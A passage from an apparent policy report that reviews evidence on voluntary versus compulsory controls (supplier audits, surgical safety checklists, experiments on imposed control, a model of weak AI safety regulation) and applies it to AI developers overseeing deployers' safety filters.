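Research on certified standards also suggests that pressure from customers matters. Christmann and Taylor's *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (2006) studied firms certified as meeting a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It distinguished symbolic implementation, which is close to formal compliance, from substantive implementation, in which a firm actually follows the standard. Firms with the same kind of certificate implemented the standard more thoroughly if their customers monitored them closely.

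This is weaker evidence about cause than the Gap study, because demanding customers may choose suppliers that are already careful, which would make their monitoring look more effective than it is. But it is still a reason not to let certificates replace checks. If firms adjust their effort to how closely their customers watch them, certificates may become less reliable when an AI developer stops checking certified deployers.

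However, suppliers that feel threatened are less willing to share information, as Amengual and Distelhorst acknowledge in their review of earlier research, and managers who consider a penalty unfair may resist. This could matter a great deal for AI controls, because developers depend on deployers to report faults that only deployers can see. A company that expects to lose its account for admitting that its filter missed photographs may say nothing. A developer could reduce this risk by treating faults that the deployer reports and repairs more leniently than faults that somebody else discovers.

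Rewards might avoid the problem, but clothing companies seem to offer few. In *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin combined audit results with purchase records from a clothing and equipment retailer known for its attention to working conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor records, but it did not order more from factories whose labour standards got better. Once a factory was safe from being dropped, it had little commercial reason to do more. Microsoft's copyright cover likewise gives customers little commercial reason to do more once they qualify for it.

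On balance, help and sanctions seem to complement each other. Help is useful to a supplier that doesn't know how to comply, and a credible threat gives one that doesn't care a reason to listen. The published version of the Gap study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), also advises companies to combine the two. However, Gap never tried threats without help, so its records can't show whether the help contributed anything. A buyer could find out by threatening all failing factories and giving extra help to a random half of them. AI developers could run the same experiment with deployers that fail a check, at much lower cost than sending staff to factories.

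### Indian textile firms nine years later

Gap's factories improved under pressure, and Nike remained a customer of the factories it helped, so neither company's records show how long good practices last when nobody requires them. An experiment in India gives some idea. Between 2008 and 2010, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues worked with a leading consulting company to improve management at firms that wove cotton cloth. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 firms. Some plants, chosen at random, received the consultants' help in adopting new practices, and the others served as a comparison.

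Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues revisited the textile plants nine years after the experiment for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. But they still used many more of these practices than the comparison plants did, so a general trend among textile firms cannot fully explain the ones they kept.

Two of the most common reasons firms gave for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Both suggest that firms neglected the practices rather than judged them useless, although some directors may have said they were busy to avoid admitting that they disagreed with the consultants. The departing managers resemble the nurse who left the invented chatbot firm. A deployer that depends on one such person could document her work and train a second person before she leaves.

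Many practices had spread from one plant to another within the same firm, but few had spread between firms. If AI deployers are similar, a developer that helps one team at a large company may improve several of that company's products, but competitors are unlikely to copy what the company learned. According to a policy summary of Bloom and colleagues' study, small changes prompted by a diagnosis may also not last as well as large ones introduced with intensive support. Developers' help usually consists of a web page, so the changes it prompts may not last.

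Losing half of the practices in nine years is a loss of roughly 7% a year, if the rate was constant, which gives a rough baseline for decay without compulsion. Assessors found a similar share of required controls missing at merchants' interim checks, ranging from about 3% to 8% between 2015 and 2023. The resemblance may well be a coincidence, because weaving and card security have little in common. But we would expect it if compulsory controls decayed about as fast as voluntary ones and merchants repaired them for each yearly assessment. The assessment would then be valuable mainly because it prompts repairs, and ending it would let the losses accumulate.

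The rate for AI controls could be higher or lower. Consultants recommend practices meant to make a firm more productive, so its owners have a reason to continue them. Many safety controls only cost money, so deployers might drop them sooner if nobody required them. But a content filter that runs by default takes no daily effort and may stay on for years.

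## The surgical safety checklist, voluntary and compulsory

A surgical safety checklist is a short list of checks that an operating team goes through aloud. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the best-known one in 2008, and hospitals around the world now use some version of it. Some hospitals adopted it voluntarily, while governments or health services required others to use it. This makes it possible to compare the same safety practice under both arrangements, which is harder with merchants and clothing suppliers because they had little choice about their controls.

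Deaths fell by almost half in eight hospitals that joined the WHO's pilot of the checklist, but barely changed in Ontario, Canada, where hospitals had to publish how often they used it. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but hospitals' reports of their own use are often unreliable. The two groups also differed in much more than compulsion, so the difference in results may not be due to compulsion.

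### Three pauses in an operation

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the original checklist, which has 19 items that the team covers in three pauses. The first pause, the sign-in, comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud that the patient has verified their identity, the operation and their consent, and that someone has marked the place to be cut if it needs marking. They also check that the oxygen monitor works, and that the team knows about any allergies and is ready for breathing problems or heavy bleeding.

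The time-out comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms again who the patient is and what operation they are having. The surgeon explains how long it should take and what might go wrong, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the scans on display are the right ones.

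At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the name of the procedure, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any tissue sample. The team mentions any faulty equipment and discusses what the patient will need during recovery.

Some of these items catch a particular mistake. For example, counting the sponges can reveal that one is still inside the patient. Others are meant to improve communication, since a junior nurse who has introduced herself may be more willing to speak up when the surgeon overlooks something. A ticked box is reasonable evidence that somebody counted the sponges but poor evidence that the nurse would speak up.

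### The eight pilot hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in 2007 and 2008 in eight cities, including Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. They counted deaths and major complications in hospital for up to 30 days after surgery. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

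These hospitals had a great deal of help, each with a local project leader, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each hospital where its existing practice was weak, and the lead investigators visited every site. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms, which is far easier than introducing it everywhere.

Better timing of antibiotics plausibly explains some of the improvement, since it should prevent infections. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. The share who received all six safety measures that the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, so adherence at the pilot hospitals improved a lot but remained far from complete.

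At one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after the checklist was introduced, although staff carried out all six measures for 94% of patients both before and after. The introductions and briefings may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how consistently teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this does not rule out the effect, because staff knew about the study in either case.

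The study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed that year. The percentages also correspond to only roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after it, so even if the checklist caused the whole fall, the size of its effect is uncertain.

### Ontario's near-perfect compliance

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly the share of operations in which they used a checklist. Hospitals reported 92% for April to June 2010 and never less than 98% after that.

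Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked each hospital when it had started using a checklist. For 101 hospitals, they compared operations in a three-month period ending three months before the introduction with those in a three-month period starting three months after it. The comparison covered 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after, many times more than the pilot study.

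| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot hospitals: deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Pilot hospitals: complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario: deaths (95% confidence interval) | 0.71% (0.66–0.76) | 0.65% (0.60–0.70) |
| Ontario: complications (95% confidence interval) | 3.86% (3.76–3.96) | 3.82% (3.71–3.92) |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Urbach and colleagues estimated that the odds of death were 9% lower with the checklist, with a confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. That interval rules out anything close to the halving in the pilot hospitals but is consistent with a modest benefit. If the checklist caused the small fall in deaths, it saved about 60 lives in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation.

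Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since about 61% had operations without a hospital stay. But the checklist was not noticeably more effective among sicker patients. Deaths after emergency operations fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a proportional drop similar to that among all patients and also not significant.

Among the other outcomes, unplanned returns to the operating room became less common and deep vein blood clots became more common. When researchers examine about twenty outcomes, one or two will often change by chance, so neither result is much evidence for or against the checklist.

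### What staff record and what observers see

Ontario's compliance figure was the share of operations in which a hospital recorded that staff used the checklist. Hospitals typically appointed a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, to judge this. The ministry did not publish how many items the team discussed or whether the surgeon was listening, so a hospital could report 100% even if its teams hurried through half the list.

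Researchers who observe operations usually find worse performance than the records suggest. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found that staff at a specialist children's hospital followed individual items poorly, and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, by Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, describes an Australian hospital where patients' records showed 100% compliance, but observers found that staff had completed the whole process correctly in only 3.5% of operations.

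That comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, because a team that missed even one item counted as a failure. Verizon's figures on card security have the same problem. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared individual items instead. The researchers watched video of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen and checked what the team did against what a nurse had ticked on the computer.

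| Pause | Items ticked in the record | Items completed on video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 80% | 40% |
| Time-out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign-out | 92% | 57% |
| All three | 89% | 47% |

The typical time-out lasted about 40 seconds. Staff ticked the sign-out as done in 93% of operations, but video showed teams holding it at the right time in 80%.

The pattern of ticks suggests that nurses ticked some items out of habit. In 31 of the 45 records, they had ticked nearly every item in the sign-in. In each of the other 14, they had left several items blank, mostly ones about the anaesthetic team. If nurses had had real conversations with 45 different patients, the omissions would probably have varied more.

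The video figures could understate safety, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. An anaesthetist who silently checked the oxygen monitor got no credit, though the patient was just as safe. But the staff had agreed to be recorded, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study covered a single operating room, and other hospitals may do better or worse.

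In interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, several health professionals said that colleagues had marked the checklist as complete without going through it. Hospitals' survey answers about testing their AI models could be wrong in the same way, since no outsider watched the tests.

Recording a checklist without doing it properly could hide its benefit. Suppose a checklist prevents one death in five when a team does it properly and none when it doesn't. If teams record it in 98% of operations but do it properly in only 30%, deaths will fall by 6%. In Ontario, the death rate would have fallen from 0.71% to about 0.67%, a change too small for the study to detect.

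None of these observers watched operations in Ontario, so we cannot conclude that the checklist failed there because staff merely ticked boxes, which would be policy–practice decoupling. The checklist might add little even when teams use it properly, because good teams were already checking for allergies and counting sponges. That would be means–ends decoupling, and closer inspection would do less to fix it than to fix box-ticking.

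Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, where teams fully completed it in 39% of operations. Compared with patients before the introduction, those with a complete checklist had 77% lower odds of dying, while those with none had 57% higher odds. These differences don't reliably measure the checklist's effect, because a team is more likely to skip it when a patient is bleeding heavily and needs surgery at once, and such patients are more likely to die whatever the team does. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the higher death rate among patients whose teams did not complete the checklist.

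For AI deployers, the closest equivalent to the checklist is human review of a model's output. A developer that asked its customers what share of high-risk recommendations a person had approved might well get answers like Ontario's 98%. Deployers could check those answers more easily than hospitals can, because reviewers work on a computer that can record how long each draft was open and whether they changed it. A content filter that runs by default is quite different, since it does not depend on a tired person repeating a routine check.

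### Was Ontario a fair test?

The most common reply to the Ontario study is that hospitals overstated their compliance. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014) reports this objection from Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study. Salgado, Barber and Danic, who used audio recordings to score checklist use, likewise argue that judging whether the checklist works requires an accurate measure of how teams carry it out. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor adherence may explain their result, but point out that Ontario introduced the checklist in line with the WHO's recommendations and much as many other places did. If Ontario's teams used it badly, other governments that issue a similar order should expect similar use.

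Critics can also object that the study measured only the fourth to sixth months after each hospital introduced the checklist. Surgeons who have worked one way for twenty years may need longer to change. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, which weakens the objection, but they could not rule out benefits that take years to appear.

Training is a more serious weakness. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 had an educational programme or made some other special effort, but Ontario required no formal team training and each hospital introduced the checklist in its own way. Most of the other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer checklist that covered the whole hospital stay. This suggests that the training, rather than the list, may have produced much of the benefit.

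Training does not guarantee a benefit either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American one in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The infection rate after bowel surgery fell by half, from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the death rate among all patients hardly changed, going from 0.9% to 1.0%.

The Ontario evidence is best read as showing that ordering hospitals to report checklist use produced reports of nearly universal use and, at most, a modest reduction in deaths within six months. It does not show that the order made staff less careful, or that the same hospitals would have done better if checklist use had been voluntary.

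### South Carolina's volunteers and Scotland's national programme

*Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina, open to every hospital in the state that performed surgery. Each hospital that joined formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives, because the organisers believed the checklist would work only if surgical teams changed their behaviour.

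Alex Haynes, who had led the pilot study, reported the results with colleagues in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). At the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At 44 other hospitals in the state, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

The hospitals that finished the programme may have differed from the rest before it began, so we can't safely conclude that hospitals maintain a safety practice when they volunteer for it but only report it when they are compelled to adopt it. A hospital is more likely to volunteer if its managers already care about safety, its surgeons get on with its nurses and it can spare staff for meetings, all of which could reduce deaths even without a checklist.

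The requirement to finish strengthens the selection. Suppose 30 hospitals join and the checklist has no effect. Half have capable managers who are also improving nursing and infection control, so deaths there fall. The other half lose interest and drop out. Comparing the hospitals that finished with all the others would then show a benefit, even though the programme had only identified the hospitals with capable managers.

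In the study by Haynes and his colleagues, death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, so it is less likely that the 14 hospitals were already improving faster. But similar earlier trends don't rule out other causes, such as a new chief executive who arrived in 2011, joined the programme and made many other changes too.

Scotland is a useful test because its national health service introduced the checklist across the country, so the results don't come only from hospitals that were keen to use it. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports figures from a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues. The rate of deaths in hospital after surgery fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014. It had hardly changed before the checklist, then fell by 0.069 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing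 it and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement.

These results suggest that a national programme can produce more than paperwork. But Scotland introduced the checklist alongside a broader effort to improve patient safety, and the study cannot show how much of the fall was due to the checklist. The Scottish study also covered a much longer period, which might help explain why its results look better than Ontario's.

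Some Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist well before public reporting began, and Urbach and colleagues expected these to be the more enthusiastic ones. But outcomes changed about as much in early adopters as in late ones. If choosing the checklist freely made a large difference, the early adopters should have improved more, though some may have acted early only because they knew the requirement was coming.

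The gap between reported and observed use also appears in places without a national order. In Colorado, the state's hospital association promoted a standard version of the checklist, and hospitals reported using it routinely. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* then drew on 854 observations in ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short.

The voluntary and compulsory programmes therefore differed in training, managers' support, length of study and the kind of hospital that took part, and any of these could explain the results. To isolate the effect of compulsion, a health service could give every hospital the same training and then choose at random which ones must publish their compliance. Researchers would need to judge the results from recordings and deaths, because the requirement might distort the hospitals' own reports.

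AI developers face the same problem if they invite deployers to join a voluntary safety programme. The companies that sign up may be the ones that already test their filters every month. A developer that compared them with its other customers could easily credit the programme for habits the companies had before joining.

### Keeping the checklist in use

There is less evidence on whether teams keep using the checklist well after the initial effort ends. The Copenhagen videos date from 2021, thirteen years after the WHO introduced the checklist, and show a team that still ran the checklist but completed fewer than half of its items. Without earlier videos, we can't tell whether performance had declined or had never been better.

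*Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* reports that compliance fell from 42.5% to 29.4% after a programme to promote the checklist ended. The researchers do not claim that ending the programme caused the fall, since other things may have changed too. Staff had worried about losing momentum without follow-up, and suggested refresher training, regular audits with feedback, and recognition for teams that used the checklist well. The hospital had not tested these suggestions.

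A children's hospital in Texas improved over a longer period. *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014), which Levy co-wrote, describes an initial problem much like the one Levy had described before. Staff used the checklist at an acceptable rate but did not complete all its items. Over two years, adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations, according to ECRI (2014), an American patient-safety organisation.

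The hospital made three main changes. It asked staff to help adapt the checklist to their own work, defined what each item required, and set a standard procedure for going through it. Part of the original trouble was that everyone expected the surgeon to lead the checklist, but nobody had specified what the surgeon was supposed to do.

Asking staff to adapt the list also let them show safety participation as well as compliance, because a nurse who knew that an item was useless could get it changed instead of ticking it unread. The hospital still required the checklist throughout, so staff can apparently have a say in a control without being free to drop it. An AI deployer could try the same with the people who review its model's output, by asking them which checks catch mistakes and which they have stopped reading. However, the Texas hospital made several changes at once, so its results cannot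 separate the effect of consulting staff from that of clearer instructions.

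## Experiments on whether imposed control reduces initiative

The voluntary and compulsory checklist programmes differed in too many ways for their results to show how compulsion itself affects people's effort. Experiments can come closer, because researchers decide who faces a control. In a well-known laboratory game, people gave less when somebody imposed a low minimum on them, though the effect was weaker in later repetitions. In a Chinese phone factory and the government offices of a Pakistani province, people did better work under looser supervision.

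These experiments studied individuals and teams, and none examined how one company responds to another company's rules. The closest work on companies is a mathematical model, with no test of its predictions on real firms.

### A game with a minimum

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, had students in Switzerland play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, is in a position like an employer's. The other, the agent, is in a position like an employee's. ("Agent" is the economists' word for someone who acts on another person's behalf, and here it always means a human being.)

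The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The game then has two steps:

1. The principal either leaves the agent free or imposes a minimum gift, which is 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the group.
2. The agent chooses how many points to give. Each point costs the agent one point and earns the principal two. An agent who gives x therefore ends with 120 − x, and the principal ends with 2x.

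Each pair plays once, for points worth real money. Before agents learn whether the principal has chosen to control them, they state how much they would give in either case.

A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected only selfish agents would always impose the minimum. Many agents were more generous than that, but most of them gave less when the principal controlled them.

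| Minimum | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled | Effect of control on the principal's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | −25.8 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | −11.0 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | +16.0 |

A minimum forces selfish agents to give something but leads generous agents to give less. Suppose that without a minimum, four agents in ten would give nothing and the other six would give 40 points each, for an average of 24. With a minimum, the six would give only 25 each. A minimum of 5 raises each selfish agent's gift by 5 points and lowers each generous agent's by 15, so the average falls to 17. A minimum of 25 raises each selfish agent's gift by 25 points and lowers each generous agent's by the same 15, so the average rises to 25. The break-even point in this example is a minimum of 22.5, where the total gain from the four selfish agents equals the total loss from the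 six generous ones. In the experiment, the break-even point was somewhere between 10 and 20.

So control benefits the principal, despite the resentment, when the principal can require most of what it wants. But even under the profitable minimum of 20, controlled agents gave only 5.4 points more than they had to. That might be enough for an AI developer that only needs deployers to keep a standard filter switched on, but one that also needs them to notice and report new workarounds should worry more, because it cannot set a minimum requirement for handling faults nobody has discovered.

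Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. In another version of the game, the rules set the same kind of minimum, and agents gave more than those whose principal had chosen to impose it. If deployers' staff react similarly, a policy that applies to every customer should cause less resentment than a special condition for one customer.

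Agents in the game could not comply only on paper, because the computer rejected any gift below the minimum. Ontario's ministry could not enforce checklist use by surgical teams in this way when it made hospitals report it. If agents could claim to have given 20 points while giving 3, the principal would lose much of the benefit of control and might still lose some goodwill.

Generalising from students to companies is also a large step. The employee who maintains a company's filter may feel distrusted, but the company itself can't, and its managers can order her to do the work whether or not she resents the developer.

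### Four repetitions with weaker results

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 people in total. They used the two lower minimums, at which control had cost the original principals money. Agents again tended to hold back when controlled, but usually too little to significantly undermine the benefit of the minimum. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair.

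The repetitions do not show that the loss is trivial. Only half of the 476 people were agents. If the agents were spread evenly over four repetitions and two minimums, each comparison rested on about 30 agents, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. The groups also differed demographically, so the effect may really be stronger among some people than others.

Participants also answered a questionnaire about how motivated they would be in imaginary jobs with more or less control. Their answers closely resembled those in the original study, even though behaviour in the game had differed. To investigate, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee however they played. In this version, the losses from control significantly outweighed the benefits.

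People therefore seem to object to control more strongly when they lose nothing by it, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys of deployers. A manager who says that stricter rules would destroy her team's goodwill may be sincere and still overestimate how much less the team would do. Records of how many faults the team reported before and after a rule changed would be better evidence.

### Factory workers who hid their improvements

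The game measures generosity with points, but initiative at work often means finding a better way to do a job. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied this kind of initiative in a 14,000-worker mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across whole floors of production lines, and hat colours showed each worker's role. This visibility was meant to help managers supervise the work and spread good methods from one line to another.

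Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were. Their colleagues soon taught them faster or easier ways to do the work, and told them to switch to the official procedure whenever a manager or customer came near.

One job was to fit covers with bar-code labels to circuit boards. The official procedure was to attach the labels one at a time, put the boards back on their rack, and later take them all out again to scan. The workers instead scanned the labels while they were still lined up on the roll, so they handled each board only once. One of the students estimated that this method was at least four times as fast. Line leaders often knew about such methods but pretended not to when their superiors were present.

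The factory paid workers a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to improve anything. The suggestion boxes on every line stayed empty. Workers hid their methods because managers might reprimand them for breaking the rules, and even a manager who was willing to listen would want proof. A woman who had worked there for nine years, and had risen from the line to a training job, said that workers knew what worked but did not have "the kind of data they [managers] want".

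As a result, the work managers saw was staged for them. One student noticed that the whiteboard in front of her line always showed hourly output exactly on target, and came to believe that the man who filled it in wrote 240 without checking the count. A worker explained that managers came over to complain whenever the recorded output differed from the target. A developer that demands monthly figures from its deployers and queries every unusual one may start to receive similarly perfect figures.

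Bernstein then ran a field experiment in which curtains hid some production lines from the rest of the floor. Workers behind a curtain could still see one another, and the factory still measured their output. Over five months, the hidden lines produced roughly 10 to 15% more than lines in the open. The improvement lasted, so the novelty of the curtains probably doesn't fully explain it.

Initiative may explain only part of the gain. Behind the curtain, workers could use their shortcuts all day and try new ones, but they also had fewer distractions and wasted less time pretending. The experiment also involved teams inside one company, so it supports giving a deployer's own staff some privacy to experiment but is weaker evidence of how a deployer would behave if a developer stopped watching it.

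A bigger difficulty in applying the finding to safety is that the harm from an unsafe shortcut may not appear for years. The factory could judge a shortcut by its effects, because slow work or a faulty phone would probably show up quickly. Workers at the factory also cut the fingertips off their protective gloves, and one said that managers required gloves for some tasks only "for show". That worker may have been right, but could have felt just as sure if the gloves were needed. Similarly, a nurse who stops reading the chatbot's drafts closely will find that nothing goes wrong on most days.

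An assessor could let a deployer choose its own methods and check the results with planted test cases. A support team could then rewrite its system prompt as often as it liked, as long as the chatbot kept declining questions about blood-pressure readings. This would work only if the test cases covered the failures that matter, including rare ones.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment, run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. Normally, a monitor in the government's accounts office had to approve the paperwork for a purchase before the supplier was paid, and could delay the purchase by asking for another document.

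The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy. These officers could spend more cash without prior approval, and monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for buying well, a third got both changes, and the rest carried on as before.

Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid for goods such as paper and printer ink by 9%, without lowering quality. Because the researchers assigned autonomy at random, this is much better evidence that autonomy caused the drop than a comparison between offices that already had strict or relaxed monitors would be.

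Autonomy saved more money where monitors tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, possibly because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait months for payment. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where monitors did not cause such delays. This makes sense, because an officer who finds a bargain can't use it if someone else holds up the paperwork.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, concludes that elaborate checks before purchases probably do more harm than good in many places, and recommends greater autonomy combined with rigorous audits afterwards. The officers in the experiment still worked for a government that could examine their purchases later, so it compared different kinds of control and does not show what officers would do without any control.

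For AI developers, the equivalent question is whether deployers need permission to change a control. If a developer takes six weeks to approve a new filter rule, a deployer that finds a gap in its filter must leave it open that long or break the rules. If the developer replies the same afternoon and sometimes catches a mistake, it has less reason to stop requiring approval. A developer should therefore measure its own delays before blaming deployers for being slow.

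Checks afterwards also suit some decisions better than others. If a government overpays for paper, an audit can help it pay less next time, but no audit can undo the harm if a child has followed a toy's advice about matches. OpenAI made a similar shift towards later checks in 2022, when it replaced individual application reviews with monitoring. PIRG's easy sign-ups as a toymaker suggest that much then depends on the quality of the later checks.

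The Punjab experiment studied individual officials inside one government. Their monitors belonged to the same government and could do little to punish it as a whole, whereas a developer can cut off a deployer completely. The government benefits from low prices, which are easy to measure, but a deployer may gain nothing from a better safety control.

### Rules that help and rules that constrain

The factory's workers and Punjab's officials had trouble with particular kinds of rules, so better rules might not discourage initiative. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys made this argument in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (1996). Some earlier studies had found that written procedures alienate employees, while others had found that employees welcome them because they make the work clearer. Adler and Borys suggested that the studies disagreed partly because they had not separated enabling rules, which help people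 do their work well, from coercive rules, which are meant to force effort out of people whom managers do not trust.

Adler and Borys borrowed their tests from the design of machines. A designer who sees operators as a source of error hides the mechanism and leaves them little to decide, while one who sees them as skilled lets them see how the machine works and deal with problems. They identified four features that distinguish the two approaches: repair, internal transparency, global transparency and flexibility.

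Each can apply to a content filter. Suppose the developer supplied the filter that the invented blood-pressure shop uses to hold medical messages for its nurse:

| Feature | What it means for users | A filter that constrains | A filter that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | They can fix breakdowns and improve the procedure | Staff can only send a fault report and wait | Staff can add a rule for photographed readings, test it and send it to the developer |
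| Internal transparency | They can see how the procedure works and why it exists | The screen says "blocked" | The screen shows which words triggered the filter and which risk it is meant to prevent |
| Global transparency | They can see how their part fits into the whole | Support staff never learn what happens to held messages | Staff can see the nurse's queue, her corrections and the harmful answers that got through |
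| Flexibility | They can adapt the procedure to circumstances | The same threshold applies to every message | The nurse can release a harmless message or hold more of them during a busy week |

Of these, the ability to repair controls seems the most important for maintaining them. A support agent who could add a rule for photographed readings in ten minutes would have more reason to look for such gaps than one whose reports got no response from the developer. The phone factory had suggestion boxes on every line but gave workers no easy way to prove that a suggestion worked. The shop's staff could do this with a small set of test messages.

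The two kinds of transparency help in different ways. A reason code lets an agent see that the filter reacted to the word "pressure" in a question about a bicycle pump. The nurse's corrections show him why the filter matters, since he may otherwise know it only as something that slows replies. Customers could use a detailed explanation to get round the filter, so the shop should show this information only to staff.

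Flexibility is the hardest feature to get right, since someone who can adapt a control can also weaken it. When coding agents let users grant standing permissions, many users do so to avoid approval prompts altogether. One solution is to let staff tighten the filter at any time but loosen it only with a written reason and a new test. A charity with a sound reason to loosen its self-harm filter could still do so, and an assessor could later read the reason.

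Adler and Borys also thought that employees are more likely to find a procedure useful if they helped to design it. The commitment approach to supplier factories relies on a similar belief, that people who help to solve a problem are more likely to keep it solved. The Texas hospital whose staff helped to adapt the surgical checklist is an encouraging but uncertain example.

This theory is about employees and the rules they work under, and Adler and Borys did not test it experimentally. Developers could test it on deployers cheaply. They could give a random half of their customers a locked filter and the other half an adjustable one with test messages and reason codes, then try new workarounds on both groups' filters six months later. If the adjustable filters let more harmful messages through, the harm from letting customers loosen them would have outweighed the benefit of letting customers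 repair them.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The other evidence in this section concerns people's willingness to work under rules, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, 2025) examines companies' incentives. In its mathematical model, a weak safety rule makes an AI product less safe, even though every company obeys the rule and nobody resents it.

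The model has three kinds of players: a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company that adapts the model for a particular use. In the terms used for the other cases, the creator is a developer and the specialist is a deployer. They act in this order:

1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the deployer's finished product, or for both.
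2. The two companies bargain over how to divide the product's revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and decides how much to invest in its safety and its performance.
4. The deployer adapts the model and may improve both further.

Each company pays for its own work, but both share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety and performance. If the rule covers only the deployer, the developer may do less, knowing that the deployer will have to bring the product up to the minimum. If that minimum is lower than the level of safety the two companies would have reached without the rule, the rule can make the finished product less safe.

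In an invented example, two companies each receive a fixed half of a product's revenue. Each unit of safety adds $40 to revenue, so each company earns $20 per unit. Supplying n units costs a company n² dollars in total, so each further unit costs more than the last. The tenth costs $19 and the eleventh $21, so without a rule each company stops at ten and the product has 20 units of safety.

| Rule | Developer's units | Deployer's units | Total safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
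|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 | $300 | $300 |
| Finished product needs 14 | 10 | 10 | 20 | $300 | $300 |
| Finished product needs 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 | $360 | $36 |
| Finished product needs 25 | 3 | 22 | 25 | $491 | $16 |
| Developer needs 15 and finished product needs 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | $375 | $375 |

The rule requiring 18 units is the harmful one. The developer can stop working on safety, save $100 and lose only $40 in revenue, because the deployer has to supply all 18 units itself. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. A rule requiring 14 units has no effect, since a developer that stopped working on safety would lose more revenue than it saved. A rule requiring 25 makes the product safer, but the deployer does nearly all the work, and the developer supplies just enough to keep the deployer from giving up.

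The last row shows the paper's more hopeful result, that suitable rules for both companies can leave both better off. In the example, each would gain if both supplied 15 units. Neither will do so alone, because it would pay the whole cost of the extra units and receive only half the revenue. A rule that binds both companies lets each rely on the other to supply 15 units too.

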